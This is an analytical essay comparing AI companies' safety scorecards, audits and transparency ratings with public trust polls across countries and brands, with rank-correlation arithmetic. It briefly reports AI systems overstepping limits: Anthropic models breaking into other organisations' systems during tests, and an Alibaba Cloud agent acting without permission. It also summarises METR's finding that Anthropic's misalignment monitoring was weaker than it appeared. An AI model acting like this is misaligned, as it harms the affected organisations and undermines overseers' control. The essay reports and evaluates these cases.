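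The grades don't show this change well. In July, the reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat but raised its Safety Frameworks grade to a B−, from a C+ in December. They considered its framework the most detailed of the nine and liked its provisions for outside review. The grade covers both how thorough a framework is and how firmly it binds the company, so a more thorough framework can raise the grade even if it binds the company less.

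### Scores for frameworks, openness and promises kept

Other groups have measured narrower parts of safety conduct. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the written frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a scheme that SaferAI had helped to develop. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

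Nuclear power has had decades to develop its safety rules, so a more realistic standard for judging these low scores is what AI companies have already shown they can do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, a practice that other industries adopted long ago and that requires no scientific breakthrough.

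*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates the openness of thirteen companies on 100 indicators, such as training data, model size and how people use the product. The average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney shared last place with 14. The drop is partly due to stricter indicators, but the companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

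A company's openness can change quickly. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's transparency index, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. People who still relied on their 2023 impressions would now rank these companies' openness badly wrong.

Companies can become less open with the public while still disclosing risks privately. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly call for private disclosure. A company could give a regulator a full account of an incident and get no credit for it in a public index. The regulator would be better able to judge the company, but the public wouldn't.

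Checking whether a company kept its promises seems more straightforward, since the company has set its own standard. In 2023 the White House began collecting eight voluntary promises from AI companies, on topics such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13% and the average company 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

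Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if they found a document, published by the company, showing that it had done what it promised. This makes the results hard to interpret where secrecy is reasonable. The average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have poor security, others may have good security that they don't want to describe to thieves, and a few, such as Adobe, may have had no frontier model worth stealing.

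At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have done so, including all the leading American ones. Mistral signed but still has not published a framework. The promise also covered what a framework should contain, including thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, stated clearly enough that someone could check whether a model had crossed them. Stelling and colleagues rated all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many companies have therefore published a framework, which is the easiest part of the promise to check, but done much less about the rest.

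The broadest count covers mostly companies that use AI rather than build it. In August 2026, Just Capital, a nonprofit that sells companies data on how their disclosures compare with those of their peers, examined 1,002 of the largest US companies. It looked for disclosures on nine topics, such as board oversight of AI and AI's effect on jobs. Its report, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, found that 498 companies disclosed nothing on any of them. Only 10% had published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Board oversight was the most common disclosure, at 26%, and 119 companies disclosed only that.

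Salesforce, a business software company, was the only one to cover all nine topics. Yet it was also among the eleven companies for which Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a promised effort to protect model weights. A company can easily publish a policy on jobs and say nothing about security, so its reputation for openness can depend a lot on which questions the scorers ask.

### What an auditor finds inside the best-graded company

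Scorecards rely on what outsiders can see, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has also reviewed unpublished material from Anthropic. METR isn't a complete outsider to the system it examines, because it proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's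 methods would reveal a greater danger. After seeing examples that the public version left out, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from their review or block it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic's decision to let such a critical review appear is some evidence of good conduct, like the shop's willingness to take back socks in O'Neill's example.

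METR has also examined how much AI might speed up AI research, which could make models more dangerous before safeguards are ready. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR then looked again with much wider access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning.

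A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could report its main conclusions and disclose the removal. Even though METR had wider access, readers can't check most of its reasoning and have to trust it instead of Anthropic.

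These audits can't show whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but xAI did not take part. A company that stays away from auditors also avoids their published criticism. Simply counting critical audits would make Anthropic look like one of the worst companies in the industry.

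### Where the rankings agree

| Measure | Companies | What earns a good score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | Reviewers' judgement of mostly public evidence | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| SaferAI's framework ratings, December 2025 | 12 | Written commitments | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | Public disclosure | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
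| White House promises, to the end of 2024 | 16 | Published evidence of promises kept | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Just Capital's count, August 2026 | 1,002 | Disclosure on nine AI topics | Salesforce, 9 out of 9 | 498 companies, 0 |

Anthropic does well in researchers' comparisons of frontier companies, leading both the AI Safety Index and the framework ratings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the six companies that scored at least 60% on their promises to the White House, and they include the Safety Index's top four. xAI gets a failing grade on the Safety Index and ties for last place on transparency.

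The measures differ more on the companies in between. OpenAI scores almost a grade point higher than Meta on the Safety Index, but the two rank next to each other at the bottom of the group whose transparency Stanford has tracked since 2023. DeepSeek scores more than twice as high as xAI for transparency but ranks below it on the Safety Index. IBM, which scores highest for transparency, isn't on the Safety Index because it doesn't build frontier models.

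Some of the agreement among the scorecards comes from shared sources. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI collected for the Safety Frameworks domain of its Safety Index, though the institute's own reviewers gave the grades. All the scorecards also rely heavily on the same company documents. Anthropic's first place on both the Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from two separate investigations would be.

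For comparing conduct with public trust, the safest approach is to treat Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the better-behaved group, xAI as clearly worse, and Meta as somewhere in between. The order within the leading group deserves little weight. The Chinese companies are harder to place because they work under binding national rules and face less pressure to publish voluntary policies. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, but they still had to decide how much credit a company deserves for following the law.

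### Do companies earn grades by publishing?

A company that publishes more gives reviewers more to praise, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor safety. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely reveal enough about it. It also has to assume that companies report truthfully about themselves.

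Removing the Information Sharing domain, which awards points directly for openness, barely changes the ranking. Recalculated from the published letter grades, the overall scores would fall to about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, and all four would keep their places. The only change is that Alibaba Cloud would overtake Z.ai, which was just 0.01 points ahead.

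This doesn't settle the matter, because reviewers need published evidence in the other domains too. Current Harms should be the least affected, since researchers can run benchmarks on a model whether or not its maker publishes anything. Anthropic is first there too, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C−, well ahead of Meta's D−. The leading group's position therefore looks fairly solid, while the low overall grades of the Chinese companies may partly reflect how little they publish.

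Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of evidence on whistleblowing. Some found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. The absence of known complaints may mean that a company treats its staff well or that its staff have no safe way to complain.

Two indicators in the Information Sharing domain depend on cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company completed the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence. xAI did not return the survey in 2026, and its Information Sharing grade fell from a C to a D. The missing survey may explain some of that fall but can't explain xAI's failing grade in Current Harms, where reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

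Mistral objects to the scoring for another reason. It publishes its models' weights so that customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that "open, independently scrutinized models" guard against a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The argument has some merit, since outsiders can study an open model far more closely than a closed one. But anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and Mistral can't take the model back. Open weights also don't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since Meta published one when it was releasing open models.

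eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises businesses that a strong score for governance or disclosure doesn't show how a model will behave, or resist attack, in their own systems.

### Do the reviewers share an outlook?

Axios points out that several members of the panel have serious concerns about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that people could lose control of it, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal founded an organisation called Evitable. A panel with more people who doubt these dangers would probably have given less weight to plans for controlling superhuman AI, and might have given higher grades to Mistral, whose leaders often play down such risks.

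The reviewers' standards probably affect the ranking less than the level of the grades. Existential Safety is only one of the six domains, and the companies that lead it also lead the others. If a more lenient panel had raised every grade by one point, the order would be the same, and Anthropic would have a B+ instead of a C+. The claim that all the companies are doing badly therefore depends much more on the reviewers' standards than the claim that Anthropic is doing better than xAI does.

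The reviewers' values could also affect the ranking when they judge military work. They treated the companies' growing defence business as a source of harm, and one criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", although the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Someone who thinks democracies need military AI might have given Anthropic credit for both the military work and the refusal. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how far the seven reviewers differed on questions like this.

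### Why incident counts mislead

Counting incidents might seem more objective than asking experts for grades. Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of documented incidents is rising. But most reports start with a user who noticed something, a journalist who thought readers would care or a company that disclosed a problem. The number of incidents on record for a company is roughly

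N = U × h × d

where U is the number of users, h is the number of incidents per user and d is the share of incidents that become public. Only h says much about how careful the company is. A popular product raises U, and an open company or a famous name raises d.

Suppose a careful company has 500 million users and one incident for every 10 million of them, and 60% of its incidents become public. That makes 50 incidents, 30 of them public. A careless company has 20 million users and five incidents for every 10 million, and 30% become public. That makes 10 incidents, three of them public. The careless company's product is five times as dangerous for each user, but the database contains ten times as many incidents for the careful company.

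Dividing recorded incidents by the number of users puts the companies in the right order, with 0.06 incidents per million users for the careful company and 0.15 for the careless one. But the careless company looks only two and a half times as dangerous, because the calculation doesn't correct for the incidents the company hid. Researchers can estimate how many people use a chatbot, but they have no good way to estimate how many incidents a company has hidden.

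Companies that look harder for problems find more of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. It discovered the fourth while preparing records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A company that never searched could have had the same four incidents without any of them appearing on its public record.

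The AI Safety Index reduces this problem by asking reviewers to judge how a company responded as well as what went wrong. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, got credit for properly handling an AI agent that had acted without permission. But reviewers can only judge responses to incidents they know about, so even this indicator favours a company whose failures stay hidden.

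## Surveys across countries

Comparing the conduct of two companies fairly is hard, but pollsters can avoid the problem by asking people in different countries about the same company. ChatGPT suits this well because people use it almost everywhere. In spring 2026, its net trust was +80.4 in Nigeria, +72.5 in India, +21.8 in Germany, +18.0 in the United States, +11.2 in the United Kingdom and +3.0 in Canada, the lowest of the 28 countries that Laughlin lists. It averaged about +62 in the three African countries, +50 in the eight Asian ones and +20 in the ten European ones.

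Age explains little of this difference. Among people aged 30 to 44, ChatGPT scored +80.2 in Nigeria and +10.1 in Canada. A lack of opinions among Canadians can't fully explain Canada's low score either. If Canadians with an opinion of ChatGPT trusted it as much as Nigerians do, the score would imply that fewer than 4% of Canadians have an opinion of it, which is implausible for such a famous product.

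Changes in trust also varied by country. The table shows net trust in ChatGPT in spring 2026, and the change in trust in ChatGPT and in Google's Gemini between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Country | ChatGPT net trust | One-year change, ChatGPT | One-year change, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | +72.5 | +9.9 | +22.3 |
| Vietnam | +59.6 | +5.7 | +31.2 |
| Brazil | +55.5 | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| Indonesia | +54.8 | +11.0 | +19.6 |
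| South Korea | +47.1 | +4.9 | +26.2 |
| Spain | +35.8 | +4.0 | +15.8 |
| Germany | +21.8 | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| Poland | +21.3 | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| Italy | +21.2 | +3.7 | +10.4 |
| France | +19.9 | +4.7 | +9.6 |
| United States | +18.0 | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| United Kingdom | +11.2 | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | +10.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| Australia | +6.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Canada | +3.0 | −3.1 | +0.5 |

Trust rose in twelve countries and fell in three, and the gap between India and Canada grew from 56.5 points to 69.5. OpenAI offered much the same models under the same safety framework in all these countries, so if people were responding to its conduct over the year, trust should have moved in roughly the same direction everywhere.

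Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand in each country. Even with 5,000 interviews in each of the two months compared, a one-year change would have a margin of error of about three points, so the American fall could easily be chance and the Canadian one might be too. Indonesia's 11-point rise is too large to be explained by chance.

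Gemini gained at least as much as ChatGPT in every country, and by far the most where people already trusted ChatGPT. Growing familiarity alone could produce this pattern, because a net trust score equals the share of people who have an opinion multiplied by the net score among them. For example, if the score among people with an opinion is +60 in one country and +5 in another, and the share with an opinion doubles from 40% to 80% in both, net trust rises from +24 to +48 in the first country and from +2 to +4 in the second. This would happen without anyone changing their mind or Google doing anything differently, as long as people with new opinions split the same way as those who already had one.

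OpenAI's safety conduct deserves about as much trust in Nigeria as in Canada. Since Nigerians and Canadians report different levels of trust, at least one group must trust too much or too little, unless they rely on the chatbot for very different things.

### Could conduct differ between countries?

Laws, languages and local incidents vary, so even under one safety framework OpenAI's conduct may be somewhat better in some countries than in others.

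Laws are the easiest to check, because the European Union applies the same AI rules in all its member states. Even so, ChatGPT's net trust in the seven EU countries that Morning Consult tracks ranges from +10.0 in the Netherlands to +35.8 in Spain. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, until OpenAI gave users more information about their data and more control over it. Three years later, ChatGPT's score in Italy was almost the same as in Germany and France, where regulators had not blocked it. Either the episode had little lasting effect on trust, or the effects of the bad publicity and the added protections cancelled out.

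Language probably makes the puzzle harder. If a chatbot's safeguards work better in some languages than in others, they are likely to be strongest in English, because American companies train and test their models mostly on English text. Canadians, Australians and the British should then have more reason to trust ChatGPT than Brazilians or Indonesians do, but they trust it far less.

Local incidents are harder to rule out. A death or data leak heavily covered in one country could lower trust there for months, and one may have contributed to the fall in Australia. But such incidents could explain the whole pattern only if they were common in rich English-speaking countries and rare in Africa, South America and most of Asia. Differences in conduct might explain a few points of the 77-point gap between Nigeria and Canada, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it.

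How useful the product is to people may matter more. A free chatbot is more useful to someone who can't easily see a doctor or pay a tutor, and people may trust a company partly because they are glad to have its product. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by almost 16 percentage points in a year, and trust rose too. Americans have also been using chatbots more, but their trust in ChatGPT has not grown.

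### AI companies beside other industries

GlobeScan, a corporate reputation consultancy, asked people about AI companies rather than about a chatbot. Respondents rated 21 kinds of company on how well they fulfil their responsibilities to society compared with other kinds. The survey, reported in GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* (2026), covered over 30,000 people in 33 countries and territories and ran online in July and August 2025, according to Trellis' *AI companies face uneven public perceptions*.

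GlobeScan's *Technology, Computers, and AI* (2026) reports that technology and computer companies ranked 2nd worldwide and AI companies 8th. Rankings varied widely by country. In the United States and the United Kingdom, technology companies were among the top five, while AI companies ranked far lower. In China, the two ranked close together. AI companies also did well in Kenya, but badly in Canada and France.

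GlobeScan suggests that people in countries such as the US and UK are probably asking harder questions about AI companies' safeguards and accountability. If so, the gap between the two industries would suggest that the public notices conduct. But GlobeScan didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and "responsibilities to society" covers much more than safety. Someone who thinks AI companies destroy jobs or exploit artists would give the same low rating as someone who has read their safety frameworks. The ranking also treats AI companies as a single group, so it can't show whether people distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

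The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over AI, found that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots and only about 34% trusted AI companies. Part of this gap may come from the wording. According to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people rated how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests and companies to do what is right. The result held over three rounds of about 1,000 people each, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it. It suggests that the high scores for ChatGPT in Africa and Asia may overstate how much people there trust OpenAI. CIP can't check this country by country because it surveyed just over 6,000 people in 70 countries in 2025, an average of fewer than 100 per country.

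In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries for its AI Monitor whether they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Stanford HAI reports that 48% did, compared with 47% in 2024 and 50% in 2023. Trust in the companies barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%. The trust question covers every company that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is weak evidence about the few that build frontier models.

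### How much of the gap comes from the surveys

Stanford HAI warns that online samples in poorer countries contain too many young, urban and educated people, and all these surveys except the Ipsos question have a version of this weakness.

Ipsos also polls online, but a constant bias has less effect on the comparison above, which is between years. Edelman, a public relations firm that advises companies on trust, surveys online too. Its *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) used quotas for age, gender and region in most countries, but none for income or education. A sample can therefore match Nigeria's age structure and still contain few poor people. This probably raises measured trust, because richer Nigerians in the survey trusted institutions much more than poorer ones did.

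Surveys that reach people offline give a different impression. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in richer countries and face to face in countries such as India and Indonesia. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans in the survey had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France. People who were more excited than concerned about AI were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries.

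Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Morning Consult's Nigerian sample represents only 40% of Nigerian adults and that the other 60% have no opinion of ChatGPT. Nigeria's true score would then be 0.4 × 80.4, or about +32. That would remove more than half of the gap with Canada but leave 29 points. Closing the gap completely would require a net score of about −49 among the other 60%, which is hard to believe of people who have barely heard of ChatGPT. The share of adults represented would have to be very low for sampling alone to explain the gap.

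People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with a statement or give a favorable answer, whatever the subject. Ipsos asks people both whether AI products excite them and whether they make them nervous, and someone who agreed with everything would say yes to both. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, but fewer than half of people there said they were nervous. Rating every industry generously wouldn't change the order of industries in GlobeScan's rankings, and AI companies still ranked high in Kenya and low in Canada. A fixed habit of answering can't explain changes over time either, such as the rise in Indonesia.

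Some translation errors are easy to catch. In the 2025 edition of Edelman's survey, French-speaking Canadians saw some words in English, including "My employer". Edelman contacted them again with a corrected version and dropped those who didn't answer. A problem that is nearly impossible to notice is that the French word *confiance* covers both trust and confidence, so a French speaker may be thinking of whether ChatGPT works, while an English speaker is thinking of whether OpenAI is honest. Pollsters could measure this effect by asking bilingual people the same questions in both languages. Translation can't account for much of the gap between Nigeria, the UK and Canada, where most respondents can answer in English.

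### Why some countries trust more

A substantial gap between countries remains after allowing for these problems. One possible reason is that people in some countries trust institutions more in general, which Edelman's Trust Index measures by averaging the percentages who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. Another is that people prefer companies from their own country, which would count against an American product abroad. The table shows both measures beside ChatGPT's score. The figures on home preference are also Edelman's, and those for India, South Korea and Thailand are taken from Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds*.

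| Country | ChatGPT net trust | Trust Index | Trust in home companies minus trust in foreign ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | +72.5 | 74 | 15 points |
| Brazil | +55.5 | 56 | 7 points |
| Mexico | +47.8 | 57 | 11 points |
| South Korea | +47.1 | 46 | 28 points |
| Thailand | +45.7 | 65 | 14 points |
| Germany | +21.8 | 44 | 29 points |
| Japan | +21.0 | 38 | 29 points |
| United States | +18.0 | 47 | 16 points |
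| United Kingdom | +11.2 | 44 | 25 points |
| Canada | +3.0 | 52 | 31 points |

Across the 22 countries in both datasets, the Trust Index and ChatGPT's net trust correlate at .64. This correlation comes mostly from the divide between rich and emerging economies, so it supports the first explanation less strongly than it seems to. Among the twelve richer countries alone, the correlation is about −.5. For example, the Dutch, Australians and Canadians trust their institutions more than South Koreans and Spaniards do, yet they trust ChatGPT much less. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) similarly found that optimism about governments' use of AI correlated more closely with trust in public institutions among individuals than among countries.

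Home preference has the same limitation, because it is strong in all five rich countries in the table other than the United States and weaker in all four emerging ones. Across these nine countries, it correlates with ChatGPT's score at about −.75, as one would expect if people held OpenAI's nationality against it, but there is no clear pattern within either group. Home preference also can't explain why Americans, for whom ChatGPT is the home product, trust it less than people in 21 other countries do.

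A model's nationality seems to influence how people judge it. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, they trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models and then American ones. Opinions of China were divided, although most people in 11 of the countries thought it was ahead of the US in AI. People trusted Japanese models even though none of the nine companies on the AI Safety Index is Japanese and few people abroad could name a Japanese frontier model. Japanese companies of all kinds also came first in Edelman's survey, where 66% of people outside Japan trusted them. People seem to have extended Japan's reputation for reliable products to models they had never used.

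Economic optimism fits the country differences better than home preference does. In a 2025 Edelman poll of five countries, people chose between two predictions, one of which was that generative AI would leave people like them behind. Among people with low incomes, 33% chose this prediction in Brazil, 36% in China, 59% in Germany, 65% in the US and 71% in the UK. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in four of these countries, and ranking them by trust exactly reverses this order. Personal income doesn't fully explain the difference, since high-income Americans (47%) were more likely to choose this prediction than low-income people in Brazil or China. However, four countries is a very small sample, and people may expect to lose from AI because they already distrust AI companies.

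The last possible explanation is news coverage, which is also how most people would learn about safety conduct. English-speaking countries get the most reporting on American AI companies in their own language, so their publics might trust ChatGPT less because they know more about OpenAI's failures. If so, low trust in Canada would suggest that trust tracks safety conduct. But English-language news is also widely available in Nigeria, India, South Africa and the Philippines, and ChatGPT scores at least +44 in all four.

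In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) examined 6,006 articles on AI from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a firm that sells media measurement. European outlets described AI's risks as more severe than outlets elsewhere did, and Asian outlets were more pragmatic. This matches the difference in trust between the regions, though editors may be reflecting their readers' views as much as shaping them. But worldwide, the share of positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the share of people expressing trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% in CARMA's own surveys. Sanchis suggests that everyday experience of using AI now influences people more than headlines do.

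Edelman found trust in technology companies about 30 points lower in the US than in China, with a still wider gap for AI companies (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). Jones attributes rising trust in China to tight control of information and limits on the press. That may partly explain trust in China, but people in India and Brazil also trust ChatGPT highly, and the media there are far freer.

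These explanations overlap too much to separate with data from about two dozen countries. Emerging economies tend to have more trusting online samples, weaker home preference and higher hopes for AI. Anything else that distinguishes them from rich countries would also correlate with trust in ChatGPT. The economic explanation seems the most plausible of the four, because it would also explain why AI companies rank well in China and Kenya even in a survey that asks people to compare industries. None of the four requires people to know anything about how a company tests its models.

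### DeepSeek and Mistral at home

DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, both frontier AI companies, received failing safety grades. No published national poll seems to measure trust in either company in its home country, so the evidence is indirect.

Many people in France don't know Mistral well enough to judge it. In an OpinionWay poll about AI tools, 62% of French respondents didn't know Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, compared with 6% for ChatGPT. As with xAI in the United States, this limits how far the company's net trust can be from zero. Mistral's can be at most 38 points above or below. AI companies' low rank in France in GlobeScan's survey is therefore more likely to reflect opinions of OpenAI and its rivals than of Mistral.

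The Chinese evidence is more informative because OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so people there who rate "AI companies" are probably thinking mostly of Chinese ones. Chinese respondents rank AI companies high and Americans rank them low, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have far better safety grades than DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trust tracked safety conduct. However, two countries can't establish a trend, and the Chinese companies' grades may be too harsh because those companies publish so little. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise national champions in a survey.

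For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, just after DeepSeek became famous abroad. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. Few gave technical reasons. Some felt pride in a Chinese product, and others wanted their data to stay in China. An office worker said that if a Chinese company leaked her data, she could seek protection as a citizen, but if the data ended up in the United States, she wouldn't know whom to call.

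Her reasoning concerns conduct, since it is about who would answer for a failure, but it has little to do with what separates a C+ from an F on the Safety Index, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Other interviewees trusted different companies with different things. A graduate student normally used DeepSeek because she suspected that ChatGPT's data might go to the US government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more, because the Chinese government wouldn't find out what she had said.

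## Ratings of single companies set beside their safety grades

Morning Consult used the same wording to ask Americans about six of the companies on the AI Safety Index during the same two months. Comparing these ratings avoids most of the problems with comparing countries, since translation, national mood and sample quality affect all six companies alike. The main weakness is that the comparison covers only six companies.

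### Trust and safety scores for six companies

The trust figures in the table are for US adults in March and April 2026, as Laughlin reports them. The safety scores are from the Future of Life Institute's July edition. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Name in the poll | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Opinion-holders who trust it | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
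| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% | 2.28 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% | 1.32 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% | 2.66 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 50% | 0.47 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | 45% | 0.65 |

The share of respondents who trust xAI "a lot" is an estimate, because Laughlin's chart omits it. It must be about 3% for the answers to add up to 100%. The estimate doesn't affect xAI's position, because Laughlin lists the brands in order of net trust and puts xAI last.

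Anthropic and Meta AI have the same net trust for different reasons. Two-thirds of Americans have a view of Meta AI, and they are fairly evenly divided. Only about a quarter have a view of Anthropic, but most of them trust it. OpenAI has the second-best safety score, yet it is among the 55 most distrusted of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks, as are Meta AI and DeepSeek, counting only people who have heard of each brand.

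### Working out the correlation

Nobody knows how many points of trust a grade point ought to be worth, so it makes sense to compare only the order of the companies. The Spearman correlation does this. It is +1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The first step is to rank the companies on both measures, giving tied companies the average of the places they share. Then, for each company, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n companies, the correlation is

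ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

| Company | Safety rank | Net trust rank | d² | Rank among opinion-holders | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 12.5 | | 8 |

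The rank correlation between net trust and safety grades is 1 − (6 × 12.5)/210, or 0.64. Among people with an opinion of the company, it is 1 − (6 × 8)/210, or 0.77. Both are positive, as expected if trust tracks safety conduct. The second is higher mainly because Anthropic rises to second place when people with no opinion of it are excluded.

These correlations are sensitive to small differences in the ratings. Meta AI and Anthropic have the same rounded net trust, but Laughlin lists Meta AI just above Anthropic, so its net trust was probably slightly higher before rounding. Ranking Meta AI higher lowers the first correlation from 0.64 to 0.54.

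Neither correlation is statistically significant. With six companies, a correlation must be at least 0.886, in either direction, to meet the usual standard that chance would produce one as strong no more than 5% of the time. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders. Of these, 37 match the safety ranking at least as well as the opinion-holders' order does, and another 37 match its reverse at least as well. Chance would therefore produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.77 about 10% of the time.

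The institute graded nine companies, but Laughlin gives no US trust figures for Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai or Mistral. With all nine, a correlation of 0.70 would be significant, so 0.77 would be too if the correlation stayed the same. But a pollster would need a huge sample to find enough Americans with an opinion of Z.ai.

### How much depends on one or two companies

The next table repeats the calculation for different sets of companies, with a small correction for ties. The correction matters more when there are fewer companies.

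| Companies compared | Net trust | Opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Without xAI | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Without DeepSeek | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Without xAI and DeepSeek | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Without Google | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| All six, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tied on safety | 0.83 | 0.88 |

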